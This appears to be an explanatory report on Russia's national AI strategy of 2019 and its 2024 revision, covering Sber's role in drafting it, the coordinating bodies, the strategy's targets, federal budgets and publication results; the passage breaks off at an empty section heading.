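# Russia's National AI Strategy of 2019, its 2024 revision, and Skoltech's place in it

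## Who wrote Russia's AI strategy, and who runs it?

The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the Strategy) is the Russian state's main plan for AI. A state-controlled bank prepared the draft, and President Vladimir Putin approved the Strategy on 10 October 2019 by Decree No. 490. He amended it on 15 February 2024 by Decree No. 124. It covers research, software, data, computing hardware, training and regulation. It is also the basis for the state grants that have since gone to AI research centers at universities, including the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university near Moscow.

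A presidential decree is a binding order that the president signs without a vote in parliament. A decree like No. 490 sets goals and leaves the government, meaning the prime minister and the ministries, to carry them out. Much of the money then flows through national projects (or national programs), which are multi-year spending programs with numerical targets. Each national project consists of narrower federal projects with their own budgets and indicators. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) traces the national projects of this period, including "Digital Economy", to goals that Putin set by decree in May 2018. The federal project "Artificial Intelligence", the budget program for the Strategy, was first part of "Digital Economy" and since 2025 has been part of its successor, "Data Economy".

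The bank is Sber, Russia's largest, called Sberbank until 2020. German Gref, a former economy minister, has run it since 2007 and has spent heavily on technology. In 2011 the bank set up its own software company, SberTech, which had grown to 11,500 employees when Petrella and her co-authors wrote. In 2017 the bank opened what was then the country's largest data center, at Skolkovo, and in 2020 it launched a family of voice assistants. When the Kremlin sought someone to draft an AI strategy, Sber already used AI heavily and was moving toward selling it.

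### The drafting, January to October 2019

The Defense Ministry had moved first, holding a conference with the Academy of Sciences in March 2018 that produced a ten-point list, including a national AI center, AI wargames and better training. The list had no official force, and Petrella and colleagues describe it as specific to the military, with little on how private companies might take part.

The first presidential instruction on the strategy named only one participating organization, Sberbank. Bendett (2019), in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*, reported a list of orders released on 31 January 2019, after a meeting of the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state development body. One order told the government to work out approaches to a national strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations" and to submit proposals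 by 25 February. On 27 February, Putin ordered the strategy itself, with a deadline of 15 June (Bendett, 2019, *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*).

On 30 May Putin held a meeting on AI at School 21, which Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) describes as a training venture of the state and Sberbank. The Moscow Times (2019) reported beforehand that the keynote speakers would be Gref and Maxim Akimov, the deputy prime minister responsible for the digital economy. At the meeting, Putin called for "technological sovereignty" in AI and more research money. Akimov said a federal project, if approved, might cost around $1.3 billion over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019).

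Accounts differ slightly on when Sberbank took over drafting the strategy. Bendett (2019) writes in *Sneak Preview* that Putin gave the bank the order in May, while Petrella and her co-authors put the date in February. Given the January instruction, the May order probably confirmed a role the bank already had.

The draft went to Putin that summer. According to Bendett, it was more specific in places than the text Putin signed. It called for at least half of Russian schools to use AI to tailor teaching, for universities to offer a free second master's degree in AI data analysis, and for AI specialists to earn incomes comparable to those in the ten leading countries. The signed Strategy promises "competitive" pay and omits the figure for schools and the free degree. Researchers at the Academy of Sciences complained that the draft defined artificial intelligence incorrectly and gave imprecise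 directions for training teachers. Putin signed the Strategy on 10 October, almost four months after the June deadline.

Petrella and colleagues credit Sberbank with writing three documents: the Strategy, the text of the federal project, and a "roadmap" that divided AI into sub-technologies and estimated the cost of each. They report that the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft contributed to the Strategy, though "ownership of the document belonged to Sberbank". Markotkin and Chernenko, writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center, also say that the bank coordinated the work, and call the result "largely corporate".

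The economy ministry gives itself a larger role. In *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Russian Ministry of Economic Development lists the Strategy's formulation and approval among its completed tasks for the year and claims formal responsibility for developing the federal project. The two versions are compatible if the bank wrote the drafts and the ministry took them through government. None of these accounts identifies which companies wrote which paragraphs. More contributors may also have been involved than the press reported. In a slide presentation, *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), deputy economy minister Тарасенко (Tarasenko, 2019) referred to a group of AI "leaders" who took an active part in the writing.

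Kremlin records add little on authorship beyond the January instruction. In a Kremlin (2024) transcript, Putin thanks Sberbank for its "major role" in making Russia a place to discuss advanced technology, not for writing the strategy.

No source shows that Skoltech helped draft the Strategy. On a page about its AI work, Skoltech lists the policy roles of Maxim Fedorov, then its vice-president for AI, in UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, a Council of Europe group, the OECD, and Russian and international standards committees. Drafting the Strategy is not on the list, and Skoltech would very likely have included it, since it lists even a seat on a standards working group. Individual Skoltech scientists may still have given advice informally. Skoltech's documented ties to the people who run the Strategy came later, when it announced that three of its scientists had joined the science council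 of the companies' AI association.

### What Decree No. 490 orders

The President of the Russian Federation's decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), takes up less than a page, and the Strategy is its appendix. In the decree, Putin approved the Strategy and ordered the government to amend the "Digital Economy" program and approve a federal project "Artificial Intelligence" by 15 December 2019. He also ordered it to report to him on progress every year and to include money for carrying out the decree in each draft federal budget from 2020 to 2030, but he did not specify an amount.

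The government missed the first deadline by more than eight months. In July 2020, Putin was still telling ministers to "take final measures" to approve the project, according to a newsletter on Russian AI from CNA (2020), an American research organization. They approved it in late August, after the pandemic had disrupted the budget, with less than a third of the federal money originally planned.

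### Who coordinates

Paragraphs 52 to 59 of the 2019 version of the Strategy cover its management. The existing government commission on digital development leads the work and coordinates everyone involved, including ministries, regions, state companies and the academies of sciences. Paragraph 54 adds an association to coordinate the businesses and scientific organizations. Funding may come from public budgets, state-owned companies and private investors.

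The government draws up an action plan for carrying out the Strategy, with the association's participation. The plan must include indicators and the method for calculating each one, target values for 2024 and 2030, the measures for reaching them, and a description of the risks. The Strategy's own goals are mostly "significant" increases, so the numerical targets had to be set in the plan. The government also monitors the results.

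Under paragraph 59, the president is to amend the Strategy every three years, based on proposals and a joint report from the government and the association. The first revision was therefore due in October 2022, but Putin signed it sixteen months late, in February 2024.

The association came into being within a month of the decree. Gref announced the AI Alliance in November 2019 at AI Journey, an annual conference that Sberbank organizes. The Russian Ministry of Economic Development lists six members:

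- Sberbank
- Yandex
- Mail.ru Group
- the mobile operator MTS
- Gazprom Neft
- the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state-backed investor

The Alliance includes all the companies known to have worked on the text. Paragraphs 56 and 59 gave them a standing part in the action plan and in every later revision. A year on, however, Petrella and colleagues saw "little visible cooperation" in the Alliance, apart from successful lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", legal regimes that let companies test new technology with some rules relaxed.

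The economy ministry became responsible for day-to-day policy. CSET (2022), a research center at Georgetown University, calls it the government's main AI policymaking body. On 23 November 2019, the government added an AI subcommittee under the digital commission. Gref co-chaired it with the economy minister, first Maxim Oreshkin and then Maxim Reshetnikov. The subcommittee considered proposals, coordinated the federal project and helped carry out the government's agreements with Sberbank and the investment fund.

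Those agreements explain why the arrangement looks so complicated from outside. In the scheme that Тарасенко presented, the federal project covers state measures and state money, while the Sberbank agreement of July 2019 covers non-state measures and private money, including the bank's internal projects. A joint roadmap, separate from the one Sberbank had already written for "Digital Economy", was to combine the two. Markotkin and Chernenko had some reason to complain of "confusion" over the instruments.

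Two newer bodies have moved coordination closer to the top of the state. In 2025 the government decided to create an AI Development Center, described in www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government*. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who also heads the government's staff, coordinates its work. The center operates as a nationwide project office inside the Analytical Center, the government's in-house research institute. Its job is to identify AI systems that work, spread them to other agencies and regions, and advise on method. The article doesn't mention any power to set policy or award grants, or any members apart from Grigorenko.

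The second body, a commission on the development of AI technologies, answers to the president. Putin set it up on 26 February 2026, and TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* lists its tasks. It coordinates federal agencies, regional authorities and the Bank of Russia, which the government cannot simply instruct. It also prepares measures on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots), computing capacity, electronic components, and the electricity supply for computing. Its brief is wider and more industrial than that of the 2025 center. TASS names no members, so it is unclear whether Gref or anyone else from Sber has a seat. It is also unclear how the commission divides its work with the government commission of 2019. Companies have kept their access to Putin, who discussed AI at the Kremlin in April 2026 with officials and the heads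 or representatives of leading IT firms, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026).

### Sber as author, vendor and funder

Sber helped write the policy, sells AI products in the market the policy is meant to enlarge, and funds university research centers that also receive state grants. Before Putin signed the policy, Gaaze (2019) warned in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence* that Gref would become the country's "AI national commercial director". He argued that no single interest could monopolize the field in China and the United States, because the military, business and the political leadership all had a share in managing it. He was also worried that Sberbank and the city of Moscow were planning a platform for experiments on anonymized data about payments, fines and health screenings, and that nobody had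 asked the public on what terms. His article was an opinion piece, and much of it was forecast.

Petrella and colleagues report that Sberbank intended to spend almost 55 billion of the 244 billion rubles in the February 2020 version of the roadmap on AI for its own business. This was the bank's own money, so it is poor evidence that Sberbank enriched itself at public expense. It does suggest that the national total included investments that the researchers think Sberbank would probably have made anyway. Sberbank's role on the subcommittee is harder to defend. The bank's chief executive was one of the two chairs, and the subcommittee's tasks included carrying out the government's agreement with Sberbank. The Strategy's principles forbid restricting competition among Russian AI organizations, and Yandex, the bank's main rival in AI, had no comparable post.

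There is still a decent case for choosing Sberbank. State companies commonly drafted such plans at the time. The defense conglomerate Rostec wrote the roadmap for 5G, and the nuclear corporation Rosatom wrote the one for quantum computing. There were few other candidates for AI. No Rostec subsidiary entered the competition to write the AI roadmap, and Yandex, which the Kremlin distrusted, did not apply to write any. Sberbank had the engineers and the computers. Its Christofari machine was the most powerful supercomputer in Russia when it started up in 2019, according to the Carnegie Moscow Center. It also had the money. In 2023 Gref put Sber's AI investment at about $1 billion a year and the return at $3 billion, according to TASS's *Putin says AI technologies are the future*. Petrella and her co-authors also raise the possibility that some officials preferred a bank because the likely alternative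 was the military and the security services.

All of this supports asking Sber to draft the strategy. It is a much weaker reason to have the bank's chief executive help supervise the results, since a ministry can use a company's engineers without making the company's head a co-chair. The president also still learns about AI partly from Sber. Interfax (2025) reported that Putin spent an hour and a half at the bank's headquarters in November 2025 on an AI briefing, which included an assessment of Russia's two main developers of generative AI, Yandex and Sber itself.

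## What did the 2019 strategy promise, and what did the 2024 revision change?

The 2019 Strategy defines AI, lays down seven principles and six objectives, and describes where Russia should stand by 2024 and by 2030, but its 59 paragraphs contain few numbers. The 2024 revision added numerical targets, new definitions and a passage on sanctions.

### Definition and principles

The strategy that the President of the Russian Federation approved in 2019 defines artificial intelligence as "a set of technological solutions" that can simulate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and the search for solutions without a preset algorithm. On specific tasks, its results must be "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual work. Read literally, this would exclude a useful translation program that is clumsier than a human translator. The set includes communications and computing infrastructure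 as well as software, which broadens the term enough that a ministry could count a data center as AI.

Paragraph 9 distinguishes the "weak" AI of the day, which solves only narrow problems, from strong AI, which could solve varied problems and adapt as a person does. The English translation uses "artificial general intelligence", but the word in the Russian original is closer to "universal". Paragraph 30 makes creating strong AI an aim of basic research and lists three priorities for it, which are simulating biological decision-making (such as that of a bee swarm or an anthill), autonomous self-learning, and breaking difficult tasks into parts without human help. The text does not mention large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

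Everyone who carries out the Strategy must follow its seven principles:

- protecting human rights and liberties, including the right to work, and giving people the chance to learn the skills that a digital economy requires
- security, which rules out using AI to harm people or organizations on purpose
- transparency, meaning that AI's workings should be explainable and users should have equal access to information about the algorithms
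- technological sovereignty, or a "necessary level" of self-sufficiency, reached mainly by using Russian technology
- close ties between research and industry, which the drafters call the integrity of the innovation cycle
- "reasonable thrift", a preference for adapting existing policies over inventing new ones
- competition among Russian organizations that work on AI

The text sets no penalty for breaking a principle and names no body to hear complaints. It also does not specify how much self-sufficiency is necessary. The 2019 strategy sought sovereignty without isolation. It called for Russian programmers to contribute to international open-source projects, easier access to work permits and citizenship for foreign specialists, and sales of Russian products abroad. But the competition principle covers only Russian organizations, so a foreign company could not invoke it against a preference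 for domestic suppliers. Putin has since described sovereignty more broadly. When he ordered an updated strategy in a speech, he spoke of technological, digital and, to a large extent, cultural and educational sovereignty, according to TASS.

### Objectives without numbers

The six objectives concern research, software, data, hardware, people and regulation. Each has its own milestones, summarized below.

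| Objective | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Significantly more articles and citations in leading journals, registered inventions and software, and applications in use | No separate milestone |
| Software | A substantially larger Russian role in open-source AI, with Russian libraries in wide use worldwide | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms, available to Russian organizations | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
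| Hardware | High-performance data centers, and Russian microprocessors no worse than their foreign equivalents | Russian processors widely sold at home and abroad, data centers that run on them, and new computer architectures |
| People | Significantly more specialists, with high pay and good working conditions | No shortage of specialists, and Russian universities among the world leaders in AI |
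| Regulation | The legal conditions for carrying out the Strategy | A flexible legal system that protects the public and encourages AI |

None of these milestones includes a number. The National AI Strategy calls for a "significant" or substantial increase in research, software and people but gives no starting point, so a rise of either 5% or 500% could qualify. All the sums of money in the text concern the rest of the world. For example, the strategy cites a global market for AI products worth $21.5 billion in 2018 and a forecast of almost $140 billion for 2024, which would mean growth of about 37% a year. It aims for Russian technology to take a "significant share" of that market but does not specify how much.

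Later in October 2019, CSET (2019) criticized the Strategy for vague measures of progress and a lack of concrete deadlines, budget or means of enforcement. The complaint about deadlines is a little harsh, since nearly every milestone has a year attached, but the one about measures is hard to dispute. The Strategy left the numbers to the government's action plan, which made it flexible but also meant that nobody could tell from the president's document alone whether Russia had succeeded.

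A few milestones are specific enough to test, and most of them concern hardware. By 2024 Russia was to have developed microprocessors "not inferior to their global equivalents" in speed and energy efficiency. An engineer can check that by running the same programs on a Russian and a foreign chip and measuring the time and electricity they take. The word "equivalents" is loose, because a modest Russian chip could match a modest foreign one, but the 2030 goal of selling the processors widely abroad suggests it means parity with the chips that buyers could otherwise get. Two other testable milestones are the opening of data centers based on Russian processors and the posting of datasets on public platforms. The promise to end the shortage of specialists is testable only if someone first measures the shortage.

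### What the 2019 text has on safety

The security principle bans intentional harm to individuals and legal entities and imposes a duty to prevent and minimize the risks of AI's negative consequences. Because the ban depends on intent, an accident caused by a badly tested system falls under the weaker duty to reduce risk. The text does not mention weapons or specify how the ban relates to national security, one of the Strategy's goals.

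The 2019 strategy's transparency principle calls for explainable AI, but paragraph 8 describes neural networks as extremely difficult to interpret and warns that people may doubt or overturn their results. The strategy treats this mainly as a problem of trust that could slow the technology down. It lists methods for interpretable data processing among the research it calls for, so the transparency principle is better read as an aim than as a rule that developers in 2019 could have met.

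The strategy warns about strong AI in a single sentence. It says that creating strong AI may bring positive changes but also negative consequences, which it attributes to the social and technological changes that accompany AI. It does not mention the possibility that people might lose control of such a system, and it does not make research on strong AI conditional on safety work, although paragraph 57 calls for studies to forecast the social and ethical effects of AI in general.

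Paragraph 48 calls for adapting the law and writing ethical standards, but warns that "excessive regulation" could significantly slow AI's development and adoption. The measures that follow mostly loosen rules. They would ease access to data, including data from medical organizations, and simplify procedures for testing new products. One clause would let AI systems make some decisions themselves, including in the work of public authorities. The exceptions are decisions that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests, and state functions that protect the public and the nation.

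The strategy's provisions on data put the most strain on its rights principle. The strategy called for public platforms to hold voice recordings, medical data and video surveillance footage, with priority access for Russian public authorities. It also required reliable protection of personal data and compliance with Russia's international commitments. But it did not explain how a person filmed in the street could object to the use of the footage, and priority access gives the state its own reason to collect more data.

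### Why Putin revised it

By late 2023 the 2019 list, which included bee swarms and anthills, looked dated. On 24 November 2023, Putin told an AI conference that he would soon approve a new edition of the strategy, with substantial amendments because of the "swift growth in technologies". The first matter he raised was more research on large language models and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*.

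Putin signed Decree No. 124 in February 2024. TASS reported that the amendments and additions ran to about 40 pages. The original decree and Strategy together fill 14 pages in a printout from a Russian legal database, so even allowing for differences in layout, the revision was closer to a rewrite than a minor edit.

One addition on the economy, quoted by TASS, attributes "new challenges" to changes in 2022 and 2023, including "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", the official Russian term for sanctions. The 2019 strategy had described a commercial threat from outside Russia, with a few leading companies raising barriers to competitors. It had also listed internet and mobile networks among Russia's advantages and included plans for sales abroad. Government sanctions are a different obstacle because Russia cannot remove them by making a better or cheaper product.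 They also made the 2019 hardware goals more urgent, since a country that cannot freely buy foreign processors has more need of its own.

The new definitions reflect changes in the technology. DataGuidance's *Russia* lists "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model", "strong artificial intelligence" and "dataset" among them. The 2019 version already defined a dataset, so Decree No. 124 can only have reworded that definition, and paragraph 9 already described strong AI. The two terms for models were new. The 2019 version referred to "technological solutions" and algorithms but had no term for a single large system that a developer trains once and then uses for many purposes.

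A definition in a strategy mainly guides planners, but a law can go further. In July 2026 Putin signed a law on "large fundamental" AI models, which it defines as programs that carry out many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least 1 billion parameters, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted when a model is trained. A billion is a low threshold, since some models that can run on a phone exceed it, so in practice the limits of the category depend mostly on the human-level condition.

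Werner (2024), in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, reports that Decree No. 124 also set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for making AI development part of the government's wider plans. This probably refers to the national project "Data Economy".

### Targets for 2030

Three of the targets attributed to Decree No. 124 compare 2022 with 2030. The decree itself is the best source for their exact wording, because officials often quote its targets together with their own forecasts.

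| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services, rubles a year | 12 billion | 60 billion | Fivefold, about 22% a year |
| Specialist graduates a year | 3,000 | 15,500 | 5.2-fold, about 23% a year |
| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% | 25 percentage points, about 3 a year |

The yearly rates come from taking the eighth root of the total growth. For services, 60 divided by 12 is 5, and the eighth root of 5 is about 1.22, or growth of 22% a year. If the target is in current prices, inflation will account for part of that growth. With inflation of 5% a year, for example, real growth of about 16.5% a year would be enough. Either rate is well below the 37% a year that the 2019 strategy cited for the world market between 2018 and 2024. The later target therefore looks less ambitious, though the two figures cover different years and products.

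The target for graduates is the easiest of the three to verify, and universities can meet it by opening more places. If the annual number of graduates grew at a steady rate from 3,000 to 15,500, universities would produce about 67,000 specialists between 2023 and 2030. The target does not measure how well they are trained or how many stay in Russia. The 2019 goal was to end the shortage, which also depends on how many specialists employers want.

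Trust is an odd target because a survey can't distinguish between people who trust AI because it has become more reliable and people who trust it because someone has persuaded them. The 2019 strategy had already included both routes to trust. It called for AI that could explain its results, and for the state to inform the public of AI's "benefits and the safety". A government that only needs the percentage to rise will find persuasion easier than improving the technology.

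The best-known economic forecast is that carrying out the revised Strategy would make possible an economic effect of up to 11.2 trillion rubles. The figure appears in *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), an account by Moscow's Институт развития информационного общества (Institute of the Information Society) of a government session that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko chaired in May 2024. It is an upper limit on what is possible, not a commitment, and the government cannot achieve it by its own action the way it can fund university places. The sum is nearly 190 times the target for annual AI services, so almost all of the expected gain must come from other industries becoming more productive. Those productivity gains are harder to measure than the sales of AI companies and harder to attribute to AI.

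Researchers at ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ, the statistics institute of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, estimated a similar figure for 2030, 11.6 trillion rubles, and 46.5 trillion for 2035. They call these estimates of AI's *potential* effect. These figures imply that the effect will quadruple in five years, growing by about 32% a year. The two estimates for 2030 are close, but that is weak confirmation at best, since the forecasters may share assumptions.

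### The proposal of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed another update at Sber's AI Journey conference in Moscow. Reports of the speech leave some doubt about how long the present Strategy lasts. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* ("Putin proposes updating Russia's AI strategy, designed to 2036"), quoted Putin as proposing to update the national strategy, "designed to 2036", and to approve a national action plan. In both Russian and English, the phrase could describe either the present Strategy or the updated one. Шилова (2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, used similarly ambiguous wording. 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, treated "to 2036" as part of the Strategy's existing name.

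The Strategy in force runs to 2030, the year given in the title of the 2019 version and in the title of Decree No. 124, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) ("Putin proposes updating the national AI strategy") gives the end date as 2036 in its opening, but its history of the document lists only a strategy to 2030, signed in 2019, and an update in 2024. No decree extending the Strategy has come to light. The later date may come from *О национальных целях развития Российской Федерации на период до 2030 года* (2024), a May 2024 presidential decree that sets Russia's national development goals to 2030 with an outlook to 2036. If so, Putin was most likely describing the period that the update he proposed will cover.

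He argued that the strategy needed updating because AI now acts with much more autonomy. To lead in the field, he said, Russia has to make people and autonomous systems work together and reorganize management, production, the economy and social services around that task. The 2019 strategy had responded to a growing world market, and the 2024 revision to generative AI and sanctions.

栾 lists four requests that Putin made concerning Russian AI models. He wants large amounts of reliable data digitized for training. He wants every mobile operating system used in Russia to have a screen where users can choose an AI model or agent, including Russian ones. The state should create conditions that speed up the adoption of Russian models, so that investing in them is profitable. Scientists should also use AI more in research and in national technology projects. Putin also proposed public-private partnerships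 to build data centers and connect them to the power grid. The choice screen is a softer form of technological sovereignty than a ban on foreign models, though its effect depends largely on which models the state allows on the list.

On safety, Putin asked for legal limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, including a definition of the operations they may not perform without human control. Vesti, the state news site that published Balakirev's report, reported that Putin also urged the country not to impose excessive prohibitions, much as paragraph 48 of the strategy had done seven years earlier. The 2019 strategy had already proposed delegating decisions to AI, except those that might infringe people's rights. It did not list those exceptions, and Putin was now asking for roughly such a list.

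## How much has been spent, and have the targets been met?

The government assigned about 24 billion rubles from the budget to the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" for 2021–2024, according to its AI portal. That is $265–325 million, depending on which year's exchange rate is used, and little more than a quarter of what the drafters first wanted. The project beat its targets for scientific publications. Progress on the Strategy's larger goals is weaker, above all in hardware, and several official figures measure less than they seem to.

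### What the drafters asked for and what they got

Kommersant's *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020) ("Artificially inflated intelligence") reports that at the start of 2020 the drafters proposed spending 125 billion rubles by the end of 2024, including 89.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) from the federal budget. By 13 August a deputy communications minister, Maxim Parshin, was writing to federal agencies about a total of 27.7 billion, with 22.4 billion from the budget. A source familiar with the budgeting told the newspaper that the method had changed but the amount had not. The 22.4 billion was for development, the source said, and agencies would pay for the rest out of their own digitization budgets. The approved plan gives this some support, since it includes many pages of AI work for bodies such as the customs service and the patent office. But the claim is hard to check because the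 spending is spread across so many budgets.

The approved budget was larger than the one in Parshin's letter. On 27 August 2020, a government commission adopted the project's "passport", the official document with its goals and budget, and put Tarasenko in charge. The plan set aside 36.3 billion rubles for 2021–2024, of which 29.4 billion was federal money. That was about $400 million at 74 rubles to the dollar, the rate implied by ICT.Moscow's *The Russian government will allocate $71 million until 2024 to support AI* (2021).

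Three measures account for about two-thirds of the planned total:

- 10.3 billion rubles for pilot projects run by the Skolkovo Foundation, a separate organization from Skoltech
- 7.1 billion for small companies, open-source developers and startup training
- about 7 billion for AI research centers

Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov* describes how a Skolkovo pilot worked. The company that wanted to use an AI system, not the developer, applied for the grant. Skolkovo checked that the two were unconnected and that the applicant was solvent, then sent the application to outside experts. A winner got 20 to 100 million rubles and shared the cost equally with the state, while the developer kept the intellectual property. Skolkovo's vice-president, Kirill Kayem, said the checks were meant to weed out "grant-eaters", who live off one state fund after another.

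This matching rule also explains most of the "off-budget" money. The companies' half of the pilot funding made up 5 billion of the 6.9 billion rubles in the passport that did not come from the state. Companies had to contribute that money to receive a grant, so it does not measure how much Russian business was investing in AI.

### Why the published totals differ

At least five totals for the project are in circulation. All the figures below are in billions of rubles.

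| Date | Source | Federal budget | Other money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2020 | Kommersant | 22.4 | 5.3 | 27.7 |
| Late August 2020 | Project passport | 29.4 | 6.9 | 36.3 |
| 2021 | Realnoe Vremya | not separated | not separated | 31.5 |
| September 2024 | bne IntelliNews | 27.4 | 4.1 | 31.5 |
| 2024 | National AI portal | 24.1 | 5.1 | 29.2 |

*Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (bne IntelliNews, 2024) gives the 27.4 and 4.1 billion as the newer program's budget. But they add up to 31.5 billion, exactly the sum Realnoe Vremya had reported for the old project three years earlier, so they are probably an older breakdown. *National strategy*, on Russia's national AI portal, gives the lowest federal figure since the passport, and that figure fits the yearly budgets best.

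The project's budget was below the amount in its passport from the start. In September 2020, three weeks after the commission's vote, the draft federal budget allocated $218 million for 2021–2023, according to ICT.Moscow's *Almost $218 million will be spent on the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). That was roughly 16 billion rubles, against 21.9 billion in the passport for the same years. The passport set 7.5 billion for 2024, which the budget law later reduced to about 5.8 billion. In October 2023 the government proposed cutting another 558 million, which would leave 5.2 billion, or about $57 million at the 2024 rate. More than half of that cut fell on the Skolkovo pilots, according to Interfax's *Russia might cut funding for Digital Economy program by 11 bln rubles*. If the portal's 24.1 billion covers all four years, and 5.2 billion of it was for 2024, the first three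 years received 18.9 billion, or 6.3 billion a year. That total is less than the passport's 21.9 billion and somewhat more than the first draft budget's 16 billion.

These are allocations, and the government may not have spent all of them. The parent program, "Digital Economy", did spend 99.7% of its 2024 budget, according to КОРУС Консалтинг's *"Цифровая экономика" в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025), but about a third of the year's money went out in December. Such a rush to spend by the deadline is poor evidence that officials bought anything useful.

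### The budget since 2025

bne IntelliNews reported that the project's management was passing from the economy ministry to the digital development ministry with the move to "Data Economy", though the economy ministry still ran the 2025 competition for research centers, according to Skoltech (2025). No total for the AI project in 2025 or 2026 has been found to compare with the earlier figures.

The draft budget that the government sent to parliament on 30 September 2026 allocates the AI project 8.7 billion rubles in 2027, 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029, according to РИА Новости's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). The 2027 sum is about $106 million at the November 2026 rate of roughly 82 rubles to the dollar, and is two-thirds more than the 2024 allocation before adjusting for inflation. "Data Economy" as a whole is to receive more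 than 470 billion rubles over the same three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект по цифровой трансформации выделят более 470 миллиардов рублей* (2026), so the AI project's share is about 7.5%.

Both figures could still change. The government has just cut "Data Economy" by about 28 billion rubles for 2026–2028 while adding 48.6 billion for digital government and network infrastructure, according to CNews' *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28 миллиардов* (2026). The digital ministry called this a routine update. Funding for AI may fare better than the rest. In mid-November the authorities were considering a 60% increase for the AI project, with priority given to spreading Russian neural networks through the economy, according to Ведомости's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026). If applied to all three years of the draft, the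 increase would raise the project's funding from 35 billion rubles to about 56 billion.

Some state money for AI goes through other programs. Kapranov (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported on a list of 24 new "especially significant projects" in digital technology, worth a total of 14.4 billion rubles. The state pays up to half the cost of such projects, and the government was considering paying 80% for those that use AI.

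### State money and company money

Russian companies spend far more on AI than the federal project does. Abashkin and Kovaleva (2025), of the statistics institute at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), analyzed a state survey of more than 15,000 large and medium-sized organizations that use AI. In 2024 these organizations spent 56.2 billion rubles on AI equipment and 30.5 billion on software. The total, 86.7 billion (about $950 million), is nearly 17 times the federal project's allocation for that year. Businesses paid for 96% to 100% of their AI adoption themselves.

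Banks and other financial firms bought 77% of the equipment and 43% of the software, for a total of about 56 billion rubles. The figures do not list Sber separately, but it is the country's largest bank, so it presumably spent much of this. Gref estimates that Sber invests about $1 billion a year, or some 90 billion rubles, which is more than the whole financial sector's purchases in the survey. He was probably including salaries and other costs. In an earlier HSE survey, equipment and software made up only about half of what organizations spent on introducing and using AI.

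The state matters much more in research. Using that earlier survey, Rudnik, Abashkin, Abdrakhmanova and colleagues (2025) found in *Искусственный интеллект в России: разработка и применение* ("Artificial intelligence in Russia: development and use") that public budgets paid for 60.9% of AI research and development in the surveyed organizations in 2023. The share for research and development of all kinds was 43.1%. A cut to the federal project would therefore hurt university laboratories much more than a bank's plans to automate lending.

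### Publications above plan

When the project's first phase ended, the science ministry reported three results for 2024, all above plan, in *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*.

| Measure | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles in top-quartile journals | 90 | 165 |
| Russia's h-index in AI | 56 | 78 |
| Papers at top AI conferences | 90 | 111 |

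Top-quartile journals are the most-cited quarter of journals in their subject, here among those indexed in the Web of Science and Scopus databases. The measure rewards researchers for publishing in a well-regarded journal, whether or not anyone uses the article.

A country has an h-index of 78 if 78 of its papers have at least 78 citations each. Citations accumulate, so the index almost never falls, and old work counts as much as new. A single paper that changed the field would add one point at most. The planners expected the index to rise by three points a year, from 47 in 2021 to 56 in 2024. Such an index rarely jumps, so a result of 78, 22 points above plan, suggests that the planners started from too low a base or that the ministry later counted differently.

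The conference measure is the most useful of the three because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Russian specialists had 33 papers at top-tier AI conferences in 2019, so 111 is more than a threefold increase and an achievement, especially after 2022. The number is still small by world standards. NeurIPS alone accepted roughly 4,000 papers in 2024, so 111 papers would have been less than 3% of its program.

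The targets were also modest. The passport has the same yearly figures for journal articles and conference papers (36, 48, 60 and 90), which looks more like a convenient growth curve than a forecast. A draft resolution that CSET translated set each research center a quota of one top conference paper in 2021, rising to six in 2024. When the project began, deputy economy minister Fedulov said he wanted solutions that businesses would use at once, not "a pile of papers".

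The passport contained targets of that kind, but the ministry's announcement covers none of them. By 2024 Russia was to have 5,000 driverless vehicles that also served as mobile traffic-enforcement posts. AI was to be used in a quarter of manufacturing processes. At least 20 medical products or services with AI were to be in use in more than 60% of public medical organizations. All schoolchildren were to study an AI module. These targets are much better measures of whether the Strategy changed the country, and they are much harder to meet.

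### Who counts as an AI user

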